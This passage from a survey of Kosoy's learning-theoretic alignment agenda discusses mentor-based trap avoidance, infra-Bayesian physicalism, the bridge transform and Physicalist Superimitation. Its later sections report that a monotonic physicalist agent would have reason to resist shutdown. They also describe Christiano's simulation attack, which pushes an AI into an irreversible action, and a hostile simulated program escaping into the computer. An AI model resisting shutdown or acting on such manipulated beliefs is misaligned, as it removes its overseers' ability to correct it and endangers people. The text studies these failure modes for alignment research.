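over its whole life, where $w_\mu$ is the true environment's initial weight. With $L = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a weight of one in a million, this allows about 1.4 million. The agent also lets a mentor take over at random times so that it can learn from what happens. On the schedule in the theorem, again with $\gamma = 0.99$, a mentor would still be in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, and about a quarter of the time after a billion.

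The guarantees also demand different things of the human and of the hypotheses:

| Work | What the hypotheses must include | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | The true environment and the mentor's policy | Never cause the disaster |
| Kosoy | The true environment paired with the advisor's true behaviour | Never enter a trap, and sometimes choose the best action |
| Bengio and colleagues | The true theory | Nothing directly, but the data must carry information about harm |
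| Ebtekar and Cohen | The true environment | Never cause the disaster (every mentor) |
| Plaut and colleagues | The mentor's policy | Act well, in ways that carry over to similar situations |

Mentors have an easier task than supervisors who must spot dangerous plans. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person might fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry it out by accident.

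A mentor who makes mistakes is a bigger problem. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) considers a learner that assumes its expert always acts optimally. If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, the learner still reaches the truth, only more slowly, but a hostile expert can steer its beliefs. Mistakes are more dangerous for Kosoy's agent, because all its hypotheses assume that the advisor never enters a trap. If the advisor once takes a dangerous action without harm, the agent rejects every hypothesis under which that action is a trap, and may then repeat it freely.

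### When the true model is missing

Most of these guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is on the agent's list of hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism was designed to avoid this assumption. Cohen and Hutter can weaken it by including every computable model, but then no computer can run the agent. Plaut and colleagues require realizability only for the mentor's policy, but they also assume that the agent observes the full state of the world and can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. If the true theory is missing from Bengio and colleagues' list and the data are independent samples, the probability shifts to the theories whose predictions of the data are closest to those of the true theory. These theories can still underestimate the harm from a new action.

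A real system could only approximate the ideal calculation. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies a predictor that is nearly as good as the ideal one on average during training. Its remaining errors may all lie in rare environments, or in situations that training seldom reached. Suppose an environment has a prior weight of one in 1,000, and the agent reaches some situations 100 times as often as training did. The bound on the error in that environment can then be 100,000 times the average in training. Planning makes this worse, because a planner tends to choose actions that lead to situations where its model is too optimistic. Suwandi shows how to set a cautious threshold so that the approximate agent defers whenever the ideal agent would. But a counterexample shows that deferring at the right moments doesn't by itself ensure that the agent avoids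 a particular event.

Infra-Bayesian theory drops realizability, but its regret bounds assume there are no traps. The work on mentors deals with traps but mostly assumes realizability. No published agent appears to combine the two. Aryal and colleagues' agent has Knightian uncertainty about a catastrophe but has no mentor to ask. Bengio and colleagues list partial theories, which describe only part of the world, as an open problem, because they could remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are partial in this sense. One of them could specify that rewards stay at familiar levels as long as the agent does what its mentor has done in similar situations, and leave everything else unspecified. Every unfamiliar action would then have a very poor worst case, even though the agent has no complete model of the world.

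Getting such an agent to ask would be harder, since an answer often has no value under maximin. Suppose a mentor in Aryal and colleagues' trap bandit could say whether the world is safe. With both worlds in one Knightian union, the worst case is 0.3 per pull with or without the answer, so the agent would give up no reward to get it. Designers who have no probabilities for the two worlds could add a rule for asking that doesn't depend on the worst case, like Cohen and Hutter's random draw or Ebtekar and Cohen's schedule. Someone would then have to prove that the infra-Bayesian regret bounds still hold with that rule.

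## Physicalist Superimitation and learning a user's values

An agent that relies on a mentor needs the mentor to know what to do, or at least how to avoid disasters. Kosoy's own proposal for alignment, Physicalist Superimitation (PSI, earlier called PreDCA), relies less on people and more on theory. The AI would find its user within its model of the world, work out what the user wants, and pursue it more effectively than the user could (Kosoy, 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*).

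In Physicalist Superimitation, the designers would write a procedure for identifying the user and inferring the user's values, rather than give the AI a reward function to hedge over. A mistake in that procedure could still leave the AI with the wrong reward.

The proposal and infra-Bayesianism are both part of the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy's programme for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With such a theory, researchers could prove that an AI design is aligned under certain assumptions and then focus on checking those assumptions. Kosoy compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.

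### Goals that concern the world

In most reinforcement learning, rewards depend on what the agent observes. But people also care about things they don't observe, such as how many people have malaria. An agent could estimate such a quantity from its observations, but as *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out, the estimate averages over many possible worlds, so a guarantee about it needn't hold for the quantity in the actual world.

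Beliefs about observations cause trouble too. The laws of physics describe particles and fields but don't specify what a particular camera will record, so a conventional agent needs "bridge rules" that connect the physical world to its inputs. In an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. The AI might suspect that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. A physicist would dismiss this idea, since nothing in physics singles out that camera. But an AI that favours simple hypotheses about its inputs would take it seriously, because "all pixels are black" is a very short description of those inputs.

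Infra-Bayesian physicalism avoids bridge rules by describing the world from the outside. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel use hypotheses that range jointly over the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in each hypothetical world where that code is running. It should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there.

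The agent's goal is then a function of which programs are running and what they output. For an agent that wants diamonds, the relevant programs simulate the physics that defines a diamond. For an agent that cares about a person, they are the computations that make up the person's mind. The goal isn't defined in terms of the agent's camera or keyboard, so the agent wouldn't achieve it by feeding itself false inputs.

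Infra-Bayesian physicalism also makes it easy to say when two agents have the same goal. Ogren (2025) notes in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that conventional agents define their rewards over their own separate actions and observations, which makes the rewards hard to compare, whereas physicalist agents all define theirs over the same set of programs. This approach requires accepting computationalism, the view that whether something exists depends on whether a certain computation is running. Someone who thinks that a mind is more than a computation would reject it.

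### When a program is running

Roughly, a program is running if the physical world would have been different had the program's output been different. Ogren illustrates this with the calculation 7 × 9. If the history of the physical world is compatible with the answer being 16 or 42 as well as 63, nothing in that history depends on the answer, so nobody has typed the calculation into a working calculator, done it in their head or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. If the history is compatible only with 63, the calculation has taken place somewhere.

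Kosoy and Appel turn this idea into a mathematical operation called the bridge transform, which takes a joint hypothesis about programs and physics and returns a set of possible answers to the question of what is running. Suppose a program answers yes or no, and the only physical fact under consideration is whether a lamp is on. The lamp is on 90% of the time if the answer is yes and 20% of the time if it is no. The probability that the program isn't running is then at most the overlap between the two distributions:

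$$\sum_x \min\big(P_{\text{yes}}(x),\, P_{\text{no}}(x)\big) = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$$

The probability that the program is running is therefore at least 70%. If the lamp behaved the same way under both answers, the overlap would be 1, and the lamp would provide no evidence that the program was running.

This calculation needs a hypothesis that specifies how the lamp depends on the answer while leaving the answer open. A credal set can do this, but a single probability distribution has to give the answer a definite probability. If it gives "yes" a probability of 1, for example, it contains no information about what the lamp would do after a "no". With ordinary distributions, the bridge transform more or less implies that every program is always running. Knightian uncertainty makes it possible to work out what would change if a program gave a different output, which is a different purpose from the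 one it has in a cautious agent.

### From running programs to a user's wishes

PSI would apply the following steps to each of the AI's hypotheses about the world:

1. Find all the agents that are running.
2. Pick out the user, and discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function, a score for every possible outcome.

The AI would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses, using the utility function of the user in each hypothesis. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes this objective only informally and doesn't include an algorithm, though Kosoy hopes a practical one could approximate it.

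**Finding agents.** The bridge transform identifies running programs, but most programs are not agents. Kosoy's test is whether some goal is simple to describe but hard to achieve as well as the program does. If $K$ stands for the length in bits of the shortest description, a policy $\pi$ has an agency score of roughly

$$\max_U \Big( \min\{K(\pi') : \pi' \text{ does at least as well as } \pi \text{ on } U\} - K(U) \Big)$$

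where the full version also varies the agent's beliefs. Suppose it takes 500 bits to describe the goal of keeping a bird healthy, and the shortest practical program that does this as well as the bird's keeper takes 20,000. The keeper then scores at least 19,500. A stone scores close to zero because a very short program can do anything a stone does.

The formula also addresses a standard objection to inferring goals from behaviour, which is that any behaviour is perfect for some goal. The keeper might want only to make exactly the movements that the keeper makes. But describing this goal takes about as many bits as describing the keeper's whole policy, so the difference between the two lengths is close to zero. The keeper also doesn't count as loving mould and being terrible at producing it, because a program that did nothing would produce more. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued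 that a utility function can't be inferred from behaviour alone, and Kosoy disagrees partly because of this kind of comparison.

The formula has a serious flaw, which a reader pointed out in the discussion of the agenda. A short program can pursue almost any goal extremely well if it has unlimited time. For example, a few lines of code that search through every possible game of chess would match the best player in the world, so the best player would get a low score. Kosoy agreed and regards the formula as a toy model. A realistic version would have to count a program's running time as well as its length, which is why the example above specifies a practical program.

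**Picking out the user.** The AI should serve only the user, but it may also find other agents, such as animals, other AI systems and its own successors. Kosoy suggests starting the AI in a room with the user, who can read its output on a screen while it watches through a camera. During this period, the user and the AI strongly influence each other, and no other agent is as closely connected to the AI. This influence also depends on what would change if a computation had a different result, so the theory again requires hypotheses that leave the results open. The designers would have to make sure that nothing else in the room counts as an agent. Kosoy compares the risk of overlooking one to *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist steps into a teleporter without noticing an insect inside.

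The AI would adopt the values the user had before it was switched on, so it would have no incentive to change the user into someone easier to satisfy. This wouldn't limit it to what the user had done by then, because an agent in this theory is a program, and the user's program determines what they would do in any situation.

**Inferring the utility function.** The natural choice for the user's utility function is the one that gives the user the highest agency score. *Inverse Reward Design* treats a handwritten reward as evidence about its author's wishes, whereas PSI uses the user's entire policy. Kosoy conjectured that, for an ideal agent with known beliefs, the policy would determine the utility function except for its scale and zero point. The conjecture is false as stated, though Kosoy thinks a modified version might be true. If the keeper never opens a certain gate, we can infer that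 whatever lies beyond it isn't worth the trip, but not how the keeper would rank the outcomes there. This gap could matter because a more capable AI might reach outcomes that the user would never have reached.

As published, PSI keeps only one utility function per hypothesis and doesn't use Knightian uncertainty to protect against errors in this step. It could instead keep every utility function that explains the user almost as well as the best one does, and optimize for the worst case among them.

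Kosoy also points out that the AI can infer the user's goal perfectly only if the user already pursues it perfectly, which leaves the AI nothing to improve. If the user pursues it imperfectly, errors in the inferred goal may cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully. The AI therefore needs an advantage that doesn't depend on the inference. It could have better sensors and more ways to act, but Kosoy prefers to model it as having a faster computer, because that is closer to being more intelligent.

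When choosing how to act, an infra-Bayesian version would hedge over whatever each hypothesis leaves open about the world but average over possible users, so the result would depend on how the AI compares one user's utilities with another's. Kosoy adds an optional second stage in which the AI also infers each possible user's beliefs, then looks for a Nash bargain, a standard compromise between parties with different aims. The first-stage policy is what the users would get without a deal. Rescaling one user's utilities doesn't directly affect a Nash bargain, but it can change the policy the bargaining starts from.

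### A theory in which existence was always good

The original version of infra-Bayesian physicalism had a consequence that Kosoy called the strongest objection to it. The bridge transform could show that a program was running but never that it wasn't. Kosoy and Appel's reason was that a closer look at the world might always reveal small details that depend on further programs. But an agent that prepares for the worst will then assume that, whatever it does, the programs it dislikes are running.

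Suppose a user values the existence of a happy simulated mind at 3 and that of a suffering one at −4. The agent has to allow for other minds running undetected:

| Minds known to be running | Value to the user | Worst case for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −4 |
| Only the happy one | 3 | −1 |
| Only the suffering one | −4 | −4 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

Starting the happy mind improves the worst case by 3, but stopping the suffering mind doesn't improve it. The agent therefore never has a reason to stop the suffering mind, however much the user wants it to.

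Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse. Under this principle, a selfish agent must regard death as the worst possible outcome and always welcome extra copies of itself. They note that such an agent would have reason to resist being shut down. They also admit that people seem to have preferences that violate the principle, since we can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing.

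This would mean that PSI ignores any wish the user has for certain computations not to happen. Kosoy suggested that the difference might be small in practice, because the AI would have little incentive to create what the user dislikes. But that lack of incentive wouldn't help with suffering that arises without the AI's involvement.

Kosoy and Appel considered four responses, which they listed roughly in order of plausibility. Perhaps only perfect physicalists have to obey the principle, and humans aren't perfect physicalists. Perhaps the mathematics contains an error. Perhaps an agent can never be certain that death is the end, so people who prefer death to some kinds of life are hoping for something better afterwards. Or perhaps people should accept the principle even though it is odd.

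Kosoy's later solution changes the mathematics. It uses a new "conservative" bridge transform, which, as Ogren explains, essentially assumes that no more programs are running than the physical hypothesis requires. An agent using it can therefore conclude that a program isn't running. In the example, the agent's values would match the user's, and it would have a reason to stop the suffering.

Kosoy and Appel mentioned a similar fix in their original work, but they expected it to interfere with learning. Ogren confirms that the new transform loses the desirable property that narrowing down a hypothesis never adds possibilities. Suppose a program outputs either 1 or 2, there is only one possible physical state, and the agent has no information about the output. Under the new transform, the program counts as not running. If the agent then rules out 2, the program counts as running, even though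 the physical description is the same. Nobody yet knows whether this harms learning, because there is no learning theory for physicalist agents.

### People who don't act rationally

PSI assumes that the user has a utility function, and many people doubt that humans have one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* answers that the question of alignment itself assumes something similar. When people ask whether an AI is safe or good, or which design to choose, they treat themselves as agents with reasonably definite values. This can be a useful approximation even if it isn't exactly true. Astronomers can similarly use the concept of the sun's centre of mass, even though it isn't perfectly well defined because it is unclear which particles belong to the sun.

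Kosoy also argues that people often recognise when their behaviour is irrational and then change it, which suggests that the behaviour didn't express what they wanted. Some psychologists and alignment researchers think that a person consists of several agents with different aims. Kosoy would start with the simpler model of a person as one agent and extend it only if it clearly fails, and suspects that several agents in one person might cooperate well enough to act as one.

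This is a good reply to the claim that human values are too incoherent to talk about, but it is less convincing as a defence of the step that infers them. Suppose the keeper wants the bird to be healthy every day but is always tired on Mondays and neglects it. The goal "keep the bird healthy" takes 500 bits to describe, and matching the keeper's results takes a program of 20,000 bits, for a score of 19,500. The goal "keep the bird healthy except on Mondays" might take 530 bits. Because Monday care doesn't count towards this goal, a program can't use it to make up for slightly worse care on other days, so matching the keeper might take 20,100 bits. The second goal then has the higher score, 19,570. PSI would treat the keeper's tiredness as a preference, and the inferred utility function would be a misspecified reward.

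A model of the user that included limits on attention and energy might avoid this mistake. Kosoy expects that building the system will require knowledge from fields such as cognitive science, and does not know how the agent detector would work in practice for humans.

### Hostile hypotheses

An AI with the right utility function can still do harm if it has the wrong beliefs. Kosoy therefore defines an AI as aligned if it approximately maximises the user's utility function according to the user's own beliefs. The AI would start from the user's beliefs but could learn much more than the user knows.

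Kosoy and Appel describe an attack on an AI's beliefs, based on an idea of Paul Christiano's. Suppose designers build a superintelligent AI called Kappa, and an agent called Mu, in a hypothetical universe, wants to influence ours. Mu could run many simulations of Kappa's surroundings in which the bridge rules between Mu's universe and Kappa's inputs are especially simple. Since Kappa favours simple hypotheses about its inputs, it may become convinced that it is in one of these simulations. Mu can then make the simulation differ from our world at a chosen moment, so that Kappa takes an irreversible action that benefits Mu. The attack can work even if Mu doesn't exist, as long as Kappa understands such universes well enough to predict what Mu would want.

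A physicalist AI doesn't use bridge rules, so Mu can't gain an advantage by simplifying them. Kosoy also relies on a conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar ones and share most of their evidence. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture. Suppose Mu simulates everything the AI sees. The AI sees a lot of its user, so the simulation must include the user. A user who reasons as a physicalist would then consider the simulation about as likely as the AI does. This wouldn't guarantee that either of them was right, but the AI wouldn't act on a strange belief that its user would reject.

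One loophole is that Mu might simulate only a rough copy of the user, good enough to fool the AI but not to count as the user. Kosoy isn't sure that this is possible, and suggests that the agent detector could be made to accept rough copies. The conjecture also applies only if the user is a physicalist agent, which is unclear. Another problem is that the AI's initial beliefs may differ from the user's. In a world without traps, enough evidence would correct this, but in the real world the AI might make an irreversible mistake first.

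Designers might instead try to give the AI a prior that excludes simulations. Kosoy writes in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* that this might be very difficult in practice.

Physicalism also doesn't prevent an AI from doing harm just by thinking. If the AI assumes that running a program never has side effects, it might simulate a hostile agent in enough detail for that agent to escape into the computer. To address this, Kosoy would have to include such side effects in the theory.

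### Utilities that look wrong to people

Two agents that make decisions differently may need different utility functions to make the same choice. The earlier ticket pays 100 dollars on black, and the chance of black is between 30% and 45%. A person who averages over this range buys it for 35 dollars. A worst-case reasoner will pay 35 dollars only if winning is worth at least 35/0.3, or about 117 dollars. So if the AI models the user as a worst-case reasoner, it may conclude that the user values a 100-dollar prize at 117 dollars or more.

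In an online discussion of infra-Bayesianism, one reader argued that utilities of this kind needn't make sense to humans. That would make it harder for people to review what the AI has learned about their values. Another reader replied that a successful learner should end up with the user's real utilities, apart from scale and zero point, and that these should make sense to the user. The first reader answered that the utilities that lead to a good policy depend on how the agent makes decisions.

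The strange utilities could also cause bad decisions. Suppose the AI later learns that the chance of black is exactly 32%. Because it values the prize at 117 dollars, it values the ticket at about 37 dollars and buys it for 35. The user, given the same information, would value the ticket at 32 dollars and refuse.

Inferring the user's beliefs as well might solve this problem. If the AI concludes that the user gives black a probability of 37.5%, it doesn't need to inflate the prize. But the user's choices may not reveal beliefs and utilities separately. A keeper who would accept a loss of 1 to keep hawks away might see a 1% chance of losing 100 or a 10% chance of losing 10. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore proposes to infer the product of the two. The product is enough if the AI combines the user's utilities with the user's beliefs, as Kosoy's definition of alignment requires. But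 the simplest version of PSI combines them with the AI's own prior. If that prior gives hawks a probability of 10% and the AI has inferred a loss of 100, it will accept a loss of up to 10 to keep hawks away, when the user would accept only 1.

Kosoy's more general response to doubts about worst-case reasoning is a conjecture that a natural set of axioms leads to the maximin rule. A proof would make the rule easier to defend, but people might still find the inferred utilities hard to check.

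### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Kosoy has since renamed infra-Bayesian physicalism to Formal Computational Realism, and Physicalist Superimitation to Computational Superimitation. The main advance is the non-monotonic version, which Ogren published in April 2025 with proofs of its basic properties. It makes much of the original discussion of monotonicity obsolete. For example, a selfish agent with several copies no longer has to care only about the copy that is best off.

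Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap. Researchers still have to define regret for physicalist agents and prove bounds on it before they can prove that such an agent is safe. The bounds that Appel, Kosoy and Pathak proved in 2025 and 2026 apply to agents that can calculate their reward and have a fixed boundary between themselves and their environment.

Kosoy has sketched a possible definition. The agent would first run experiments on a simulator and then write a program to control its actions in the world. It would learn about computations, which it can usually repeat without lasting harm, and rely on its prior for physical facts that would be dangerous to test. However, Kosoy deliberately ignores the side effects of the experiments, including the possibility that a hostile program escapes.

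Gergely Szűcs has studied rewards that depend on hidden facts, a more conventional way to give an agent goals about more than its observations. Szűcs's *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the framework to quantum physics and describes it as "still somewhat tentative". In January 2026, Kosoy was inviting applications from researchers who wanted a mentor.

PSI is still an informal model, the first of four stages that *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets out. The next three are a rigorous model with unrealistic assumptions, a model that people could conceivably build if they had a hundred years and all other AI development stopped, and a working system. Kosoy gives priority to the underlying theory of agents, which could also help researchers analyse other approaches to alignment. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the programme would lead to a solution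 but much less sure that it would do so in time. AI may speed up the work. One reviewer of the agenda suggested that automated researchers could take on its open problems, and GPT-6 Astra has already improved one of Kosoy and Pathak's bounds.

The proposal would leave little room for error if someone built it. PSI places no limits on the AI's knowledge, methods or impact, which Kosoy counts as an advantage because limits would make the AI less capable. Kosoy is also pessimistic about approaches based on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, because the concept seems unnatural and hard to formalise. Kosoy expects that aligning a full superintelligence with something like PSI would be easier than building a safely restricted one. The designers would therefore have to know that the AI was aligned before switching it on. Kosoy would look for evidence of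 this in a detailed mathematical theory, with assumptions tested by experiments and checked against other sciences.
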